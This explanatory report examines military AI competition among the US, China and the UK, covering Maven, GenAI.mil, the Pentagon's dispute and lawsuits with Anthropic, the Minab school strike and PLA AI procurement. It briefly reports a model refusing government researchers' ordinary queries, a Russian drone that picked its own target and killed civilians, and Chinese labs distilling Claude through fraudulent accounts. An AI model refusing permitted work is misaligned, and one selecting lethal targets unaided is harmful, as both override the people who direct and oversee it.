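# Military AI Competition among the United States, China and the UK, and How Allies Share the Technology

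## What are these countries competing for, and what does the competition depend on?

In military AI competition, rival states try to put artificial intelligence into their armed forces and intelligence agencies sooner or more effectively than each other. The United States and China are the main competitors. Each wants to find targets, decide and act faster than the other. Each also wants to lead in the underlying technology, because the leader has a large say in who else gets it. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that the US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026 described China as the most capable competitor in AI and judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. This is an American view of China's aims, but Washington bases its plans on it.

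The United Kingdom has more limited aims than the United States or China, and it cannot match either in money or computing power. It wants forces that can fight alongside American ones without depending on American suppliers for everything. Its new Defence Investment Plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks (2026), a defence policy publication.

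Much of the competition now depends on AI models, which are programs that get their abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running one takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

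### Five kinds of use

Military and intelligence uses of AI fall roughly into five kinds: intelligence analysis, decision support and targeting, autonomous vehicles and weapons, cyber operations, and logistics and office work. Weapons are a small part of the list, though they get most of the attention. *AI Beyond Weapons* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists 18 tasks that come before any use of force, in command and control, information management, logistics and training.

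Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read or watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. AI can do the first review, and recently it has done more. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report that the CIA produced with AI and no human involvement, but does not identify the report's subject or assess its quality. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024.

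A decision-support system sorts information and proposes options or targets to a human who decides. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS, Maven first combines many data sources on one map; the US command for the Middle East used 179 in 2024. Image-recognition models then label possible targets in satellite or drone video, and a human checks the labels. Once a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The same work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

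In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven matched the output of the main targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. The wartime evidence is less clear. CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what it says was possible before. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), written in the war's first weeks, cautioned that outsiders could not tell exactly how, or how much, American forces were using such tools. Maven is certainly widely used, by more than 100,000 personnel according to a Pentagon official's count from September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

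An autonomous vehicle moves without a person steering it, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The distinction matters because drones with some AI guidance are now common. In Ukraine, both sides use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, where an operator picks the target and software keeps the drone locked on to it for the final seconds, after jamming has cut the radio link.

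On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone that chose its own target killed three civilians in Ukraine. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators launched the drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia with no radio link back to them. On arrival, its software selected a target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone missed and struck an apartment building. This account comes from Ukrainian officers and from investigators who examined the wreckage. Russia is not one of the three countries in this report, but no case involving them has comparable public detail.

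Cyber operations cover breaking into computer networks and defending them. AI helps find weaknesses and lets a small team attack many organisations in quick succession. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including networks that the CIA and FBI use. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* carries the story and the Chinese embassy's response that China opposes and cracks down on hacking. The attribution relies on unnamed US officials.

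Logistics and office work attract the least attention but have by far the most users. Staff of the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) can use military versions of commercial chatbots on a secure website called GenAI.mil, typically for personnel paperwork, contracting and supply-chain management. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the platform at 1.7 million users at the start of September. Three weeks later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure. Neither figure measures how much time the software saves.

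### The inputs

All five uses depend on the same six inputs: chips, models, data, skilled people, energy, and the ability to put software into use. A shortage of any one limits what a country can do with the rest.

The United States is strongest in chips, but it depends on a Taiwanese company to make them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, found that the country held about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, compared with 15% for China. But *Research and Development*, part of a yearly index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC's expansion in the United States began production only in 2025. A war over Taiwan would therefore threaten the supply of chips that both sides want for fighting it.

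The United States also leads in AI models and China is second, though analysts disagree about how far behind it is. Britain has few frontier models of its own and no guaranteed access to other countries' models.

Countries are harder to rank on data, because armed forces do not publish what they hold. The United States has years of sensor feeds and recent combat records. China has fought no large war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data of its own. Britain gained a partial substitute in August 2026, when it became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. It can train military systems there on battlefield data.

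The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) finds that the number of AI scholars moving there has dropped 89% since 2017. China leads in the number of publications and patents. Britain's greatest strengths are also talent and research.

China is ahead in energy infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This lead matters more as data centres grow. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

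The competition also depends on getting working software out of the laboratory and into units that trust it and have practised with it. Maven and GenAI.mil are US examples. Yet Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the gap between a prototype and trusted operational use is the Pentagon's biggest obstacle, ahead of any lack of technology. The same article argues that China has an edge here because its policy of military-civil fusion lets it bring civilian companies directly into the modernisation of its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). This is plausible, but China's power to direct companies doesn't show how well PLA units use what those companies supply, which is much harder to see from outside.

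### Why private, general-purpose models changed the contest

Governments paid for and owned many of the decisive military technologies of the twentieth century, above all nuclear weapons, but frontier AI came from companies that built it mainly to sell to civilians. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US government spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025. The two figures measure different things, and the first presumably leaves out secret programmes, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Private companies also own most of the computing power, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

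The state has become a customer, and a supplier can refuse its terms or leave. Google withdrew from the Pentagon's Maven programme in 2018 after its employees protested. In 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude supplied Maven's language abilities, refused to drop contract terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. A judge found the Pentagon's designation unlawful in August. The Pentagon could not quickly replace Anthropic. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted that the department had relied on one AI vendor and that fitting another company's model into classified systems takes a lot of work.

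Governments still have some control. They own the weapons, the secret data and the classified networks, and a commercial model is of little use for targeting until it is connected to these. China's government also has more legal power over its companies than the US government has over American ones.

The other change is that one model can do both civilian and military work. The same software can summarise patient records or intercepted messages. Businesses use Claude for writing and programming, and American forces used it in Iran through Maven. In China, DeepSeek's models are part of the PLA's effort to modernise its military hospitals, according to an analysis cited by The Cipher Brief. Restricting missile exports inconveniences few civilians, but restricting a general-purpose model also cuts off foreign hospitals, universities and paying customers.

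Civilian sales also give rivals access to AI models that militaries use. Through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a rival can acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without stealing a weapon's blueprints. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* recounts Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had sent Claude millions of queries through around 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

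### Four ways an ally can receive a capability

An ally that cannot build a capability without help can get it as a finished weapon, an internet service, or a copy of a model's weights, or it can get chips and build the capability itself. The main difference between these options is what the supplier can take back after a dispute.

| What the ally receives | What the supplier can later withdraw | What the ally keeps |
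|---|---|---|
| A finished weapon | Spare parts, ammunition, repairs and software updates | The weapon, in declining condition |
| A service over the internet | All access, at once, or particular uses of it | Its own data and past results |
| A copy of the weights | Newer versions, technical help and the legal licence | A working model that ages |
| Chips | Further deliveries, repairs and software support | Computing power that falls behind newer chips |

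When a supplier withdraws support for a finished weapon, the effect is usually slow. An aircraft without parts or updates still flies for a while. British politicians nonetheless worry about a "kill switch", which War on the Rocks uses to mean deliberate disruption by a foreign supplier, and about the more ordinary risk that a service fails by accident.

The internet service is the most fragile of the four, and either the supplier or an enemy can interrupt it. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, for instance, gives access to its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons or field equipment. Needing a connection hardly matters for paperwork in London, but it means a unit whose communications are jammed can't use the service.

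A copy of a model's weights cannot practically be recalled, since the holder can run it on machines with no outside connection. But the leading American companies mostly sell access and keep their best weights private, while many of the capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run, come from Chinese developers. An ally that wants independence from the United States may therefore find that the easiest copy to obtain is Chinese, and it will still need chips to run it.

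Chips give an ally the most freedom but also require the most from it, because it must supply the people, data and electricity itself. They are also hard to track once delivered. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that retail from $249, in the group of drones that included the one that hit Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track each one after resale. Ukrainian intelligence found another in a Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western restrictions began. Data-centre processors are bulkier and need more support, so these cases are only a partial guide to how hard they are to track.

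Many purchases mix these forms. The American version of Maven combines Palantir's software with another company's language model, so a buyer of a similar system would depend on both.

### The rules and groupings that govern access

A supplier company can rarely decide all this alone, because export controls require government permission before listed goods, software or knowledge reach foreigners. The United States has one set of rules for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and another for goods with both civilian and military uses, which includes the chip rules. If an engineer in California shows a controlled design to a British colleague in the same office, American law treats that as an export to Britain, known as a deemed export. Joint research between allies can therefore need a licence even when nothing crosses a border.

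Britain is better placed than most states because it belongs to two groupings, Five Eyes and AUKUS. Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing arrangement of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which grew out of a 1946 British–American agreement on intercepted communications. AUKUS is a pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. Its first part will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second, Pillar II, covers other advanced military technology, including AI.

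Neither arrangement entitles Britain to a private company's newest model. Britain comes closest to such access through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. According to War on the Rocks, that access depends on trust and goodwill, both of which are scarce.

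## How is the United States putting AI into its forces and intelligence agencies?

The United States is mostly buying commercial AI models and trying to get them into use quickly. The current plan is in a six-page memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, sent to military leaders on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and describes military AI as a race in which speed wins. The memorandum also hardened a contract dispute with Anthropic that had begun the previous autumn, by ordering officials to stop accepting the kind of limits Anthropic wanted.

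### The January 2026 memorandum

The plan starts with seven Pace-Setting Projects. Each has a single leader, who must show progress to the deputy secretary every month. Each project's intended users were due to give a first demonstration by 9 July.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Fighting | Elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it, then expand the ones that work |
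| Agent Network | Fighting | AI agents that help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Fighting | Better and faster simulations, to stay ahead of enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterring enemies with changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
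| GenAI.mil | Administration | Commercial models for all three million staff, at every level of classification |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | A standard way to build and deploy AI agents for office work |

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out steps instead of only answering questions. Agent Network therefore brings AI closest to decisions about killing, although Hegseth describes it as decision support. Open Arsenal's goal of producing weapons in hours is believable for software, such as a cyber tool, but much less so for anything built in a factory. Project Grant is the hardest to picture because the memorandum's one-sentence description mentions no product.

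The rules that come with the projects may matter more than the projects, because the rules apply to the whole department. Hegseth ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. He also made meeting this deadline a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Military exercises that make no serious use of AI now face a budget review.

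The memorandum gave every part of the department 30 days to hand over an up-to-date catalogue of its data. It lets the AI office order the release of any department data to a cleared user with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses a request from the office must justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days.

Another order gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that signs such a contract cannot forbid any use the law permits. The limits then come from legislation and the department's own policies, which it can change.

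Hegseth justifies all this by arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. In the memorandum, he doesn't estimate either risk or distinguish between a chatbot that drafts contracts and an agent that proposes targets, whose errors would do far more harm. The department has held to this position. In September, its chief AI officer responded to calls to slow AI development by describing a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", Graham reported.

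### What had arrived by late 2026

GenAI.mil has the clearest public results. It grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million between its launch in December 2025 and June 2026 (Constantin, 2026). Constantin calls these daily users, which is doubtful. Kelley (2026) reports almost 1.7 million users in July and doesn't call them daily. In September the department announced that the platform had reached two million users in one week, which would be an unlikely thing to announce if 1.5 million people had been logging in every day since June. Still, two million is about two-thirds of the people the platform is meant for.

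According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the platform ran on Google's Gemini at first, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it only in September. This suggests that the department adds new models to its networks more slowly than Hegseth would like, though it isn't a direct test of the 30-day rule, because adding a new supplier takes more work than updating a model from an existing one.

Some units report large time savings. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. His team worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell to build an agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another of the team's agents, for officials guarding the football World Cup, cut the time for an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Army recruiters have a chatbot that tells them which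 waiver an applicant needs. Hetrick presumably chose his best examples, so they are weak evidence of what an average user saves.

The data rules have had an effect, but the work is unfinished. Andrew Mapes, the second-ranking official in the AI office, said in October that the department's leaders now expect everyone to share data. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the office's data programme has 800 sources. At the same event, officials from the agency that buys the forces' spare parts said they were still working towards a single authoritative source for supply data. Wider sharing also creates a new security problem. Garrett Lee, who sells security software to government agencies for Broadcom, said an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans could work out which units are least ready to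 fight, even if no single document contains that assessment.

The Pentagon's oversight of AI has grown more slowly than its use of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. AI officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

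Less is public about the combat projects. Swarm Forge's monthly progress reports go to the deputy secretary, and the memorandum sets no overall budget. The money comes from existing AI programmes, the 2025 tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, and a reserve held back from other budgets. Maven remains the main example of AI used in military operations, and Claude, the language model inside it, became the centre of the year's largest dispute over military AI.

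### The break with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side contests. From March 2025 national security agencies had their own version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. After 18 months of vetting, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

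Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, had applied from the start but existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He objected to the surveillance uses partly because he thought AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law protects people less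 than it seems to.

The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and commanders decide how to fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. A spokesman also said that the department sought neither of the things Anthropic feared, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD (2026), a Maryland radio station. If so, the quarrel was more about who sets the limits than about any planned use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. This offered some flexibility, but it understandably alarmed people who plan military operations.

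Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government. These threats are hard to reconcile, since using the Act would imply that the government needs a company it was also threatening to label too dangerous to buy from.

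Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and two days later the department's chief information officer gave all its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The Air Force issued its own removal order in July and reversed it in August.

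### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each law, and got opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before her defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do that, and concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft contract and written that they were "very close". The government had also retreated from its original claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the department was running it. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but stressed that the department was free to choose another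 supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law firm Steptoe explains the difference in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority read the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 as not requiring hostile intent. Hegseth needed only a reasonable belief that Claude could fail in an operation, and the judges deferred to him on national security. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that this law, too, requires malice. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), so the two courts disagree about why Hegseth acted.

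Some of the majority's evidence is weak. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency. According to Lin's order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority also gave weight to Anthropic's ability, in theory, to push updates to its software, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin had found that nobody can update a Claude model that way. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

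The worry about replacements is still reasonable, especially given the department's own policy. It wants every new model within 30 days, so it will keep installing software it has had little time to examine. But this is true of any supplier, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. The risk that a model will refuse an order or behave unpredictably is therefore a weak reason to exclude one model rather than test them all.

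The loss in Washington matters more to contractors than the win in San Francisco, because the government needed only one valid designation. Companies that build Claude into products for the department risk breaching their contracts.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later, 17 former senior security officials who had served under presidents of both parties backed the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it, and that AI companies will avoid building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* lists Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan among the signatories.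 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, telling the court that the case raises no broad legal question.

The full court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on, though Henderson's dissent may help Anthropic.

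On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news report. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two restrictions in Lin's account of the negotiations. Either Michael was describing Anthropic's older or standard terms, or the two sides no longer agree on what they were arguing about.

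### The companies that took the work, and the model the government still wanted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that by 1 May the department had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Hegseth's memorandum required "any lawful use" language in all such contracts by early July, so these companies have presumably accepted it, though perhaps not all in the same form. OpenAI and the department described a "safety layer" in their arrangement, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. He was writing about a rival on the day he lost the business, so his judgment deserves somewhat less weight.

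On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software and that no other supplier could easily replace. Anthropic briefed senior officials on it before releasing it to anyone outside the company. Within weeks, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so if the reports are right, one branch of the department was using Anthropic's newest model while the rest had orders to remove the company's products.

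Michael defended the difference in May by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. The distinction has some logic, since patching software is different from choosing targets, but it doesn't fit well with the department's original argument that Anthropic was a hostile company whose software might contain hidden back doors. An agency that believed this would be unlikely to let the company's model examine its code. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain the contradiction. The public evidence that the NSA uses Mythos still comes from press reports, not an official statement, and the former officials' brief in October refers only to the Pentagon's continued interest in the model. Anthropic's relations with Washington remained erratic in other ways, and in June the Commerce Department briefly imposed export controls on two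 of the company's models.

### AI in the Venezuela and Iran operations

Press reports in February 2026 linked Claude to the American raid that had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the month before, but the available evidence does not show what Claude did in the raid or whether the result depended on it. The nearest thing to official evidence is Michael's statement to the court in San Francisco that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during an operation, in a remark to a company that supplies the department with operational software. Lin's order does not name the operation or specify whether the executive's doubts concerned Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

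Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has confirmed that American forces used AI against Iran. He said that AI systems helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while humans made the final decisions about what to strike and when. In March the Washington Post reported that Maven was also generating and ranking targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Both accounts can be true, because a person can approve every strike and still depend on software for the list of possible targets and much of the information about each one.

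In the worst known failure, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A United Nations investigation found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

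The Pentagon has investigated too, but it had not published its report by late October. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials had nearly finished the investigation months earlier, and Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the elections. The House and Senate have both drafted provisions to force its release. The public therefore knows about the American findings only from Bloomberg News, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, and from newspapers that repeated its reporting.

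By that account, the error came from the main targeting database, which still listed the school's site as a military facility. The land had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By about 2017, satellite pictures showed walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound, and a year later they showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Planners saw the outdated entry in Maven, and the officials told Bloomberg that some planners trusted the software to catch old or contradictory intelligence. The officials also blamed the rushed pace of targeting and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians.

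Palantir disputes that its software caused the strike. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven. The company is probably right about the contract, but users may still have believed that the software checked for stale data. A planner who believes that has less reason to check the data personally.

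No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school without human involvement or misread an image of it. Maven contained Claude at the time, but this alone does not show that the language model helped select the target. The officials describe a human and clerical error that AI-assisted targeting passed along quickly and nobody stopped.

Hegseth's memorandum, issued seven weeks before the strike, includes data rules meant to connect systems like the one that held the analyst's note. Had those rules already worked, the planners might have seen that the site had changed. But the memorandum also treats testing and review as obstacles, which would have made another part of the problem worse, since the people in Minab needed someone to slow down and look at a recent photograph.

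## How is China putting AI into its armed forces?

China wants AI for much the same work as the United States, and it also buys a lot of it from commercial firms. Court filings and leaks have revealed a good deal about how American forces use Claude and Maven, but most of the public evidence about the PLA, China's armed forces, comes from its doctrine and its requests to companies for software. These sources are much better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has.

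### What "intelligentized" war means

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three stages. In the first, mechanisation, the PLA acquired modern machinery. The second, informatisation, connects that machinery through networks and data. The third, translated as "intelligentization", adds AI and other new technologies. Beijing believes it must go through these stages to keep pace with changes in how wars are fought, as Stokes (2024) explained in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, his testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress. In practice, the PLA is working on the second and third stages at the same time.

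AI is supposed to serve an older PLA doctrine. PLA strategists consider information the decisive element of modern war, and their theory of system destruction warfare calls for paralysing an enemy by hitting the parts that hold its forces together, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts. Those parts are hard to find and strike before the enemy moves or replaces them. Under a newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare, AI would do part of this work. Software would combine data from satellites, ships, aircraft and other sources, identify the weak points, and help commanders choose among them quickly. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) traces these ideas through Chinese military texts and the Pentagon's yearly reports on China. It comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has done most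 of the detailed public research on how the PLA buys AI.

China's 2017 national AI plan called for AI to support command and decision-making, "military deduction" (roughly, war-gaming) and defence equipment. The main change since then has been in the quality of the software the PLA can buy.

The PLA also wants decision-support systems because its leaders do not fully trust their own officers' judgement. Probasco and colleagues think this makes such systems more important to the PLA than to other armed forces. The American programme is meant mostly to help commanders work faster, while the Chinese one is also meant to make up for commanders' weaknesses.

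In an earlier study of contracts from 2020, CSET found that the PLA saw the United States as both its "strong enemy" and a model for developing AI. PLA units were then working on undersea vehicles and on ways to jam American sensors and networks, which PLA leaders judged especially vulnerable.

### What the PLA has asked companies to build

For the 2026 study, Probasco and her colleagues examined more than 9,000 unclassified requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to identify and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves. They didn't count how many requests fell into each category, because many were vague or covered several tasks. Their examples show the range of things the PLA wants, but not which it wants most.

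Several requests concern command at the highest level. One system would search news, social media and business data to forecast political events, and another would help commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". For lower levels of command, the PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, which sounds like a drone swarm or something similar. It also wanted communications that keep a swarm working together when the enemy jams its signals.

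Most targeting requests cover the early steps of finding an object, locating and identifying it, and tracking it. A few cover assessing damage after a strike. The PLA pays particular attention to the sea, requesting AI that could pick out submarines in sonar data, improve the homing of torpedoes and predict underwater temperatures, which affect how sound travels. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan, so this work has an obvious military purpose even when an individual request could also serve ocean research. Requests about satellites are shorter and harder to interpret, since the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object under observation.

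The PLA treats people's beliefs and emotions as a separate field of battle, which it calls the cognitive domain. It has requested an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library, then put faces from it onto people in other videos. Another requested system would use a language model to study the online lives of chosen targets in order to influence them. Some of this work is defensive, since the PLA also asked for tools to detect deepfakes, including four separate detection models.

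The cyber requests also cover both offense and defense. One describes a defensive platform that hunts for intruders, lures them into decoy systems and traces where they came from. Another would test how well various encryption methods hold up, and mentions what is probably MISTY1, which the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Breaking a retired cipher wouldn't expose current messages, but it would be useful to anyone who had stored Japan's old ones. This inference by Probasco and colleagues is fairly speculative.

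Many requests had small budgets and allowed only three to six months for delivery, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting, trying many things cheaply and expecting some to fail. They also argue that Beijing is betting on small gains that add up rather than waiting for a breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

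A tender cannot show whether anyone delivered the requested product, whether it worked, or whether a unit now uses it. The sample excludes the PLA's classified purchases, which presumably include its most important ones. Other researchers will struggle to check the findings because the documents have disappeared from the internet and the paper deliberately does not cite individual ones.

### How a civilian firm becomes a military supplier

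China has tried to connect its civilian and military industries for decades. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods, mainly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of defence policy. It is meant to bring civilian technology into the armed forces and make the old arms makers compete. Officials now use the phrase less in public, but the goals have not changed.

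Companies and universities usually get into military work through public tenders. A PLA unit or laboratory posts a request, they bid, and the PLA publishes a notice naming the winner and usually its closest rivals. The first contract is often small, but it is valuable partly because a new supplier that does well can be invited to bid for non-public contracts, often at better margins than civilian sales bring. Registered military suppliers can also get government subsidies. Many tenders require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which works against the policy's aims by shutting out the newest firms.

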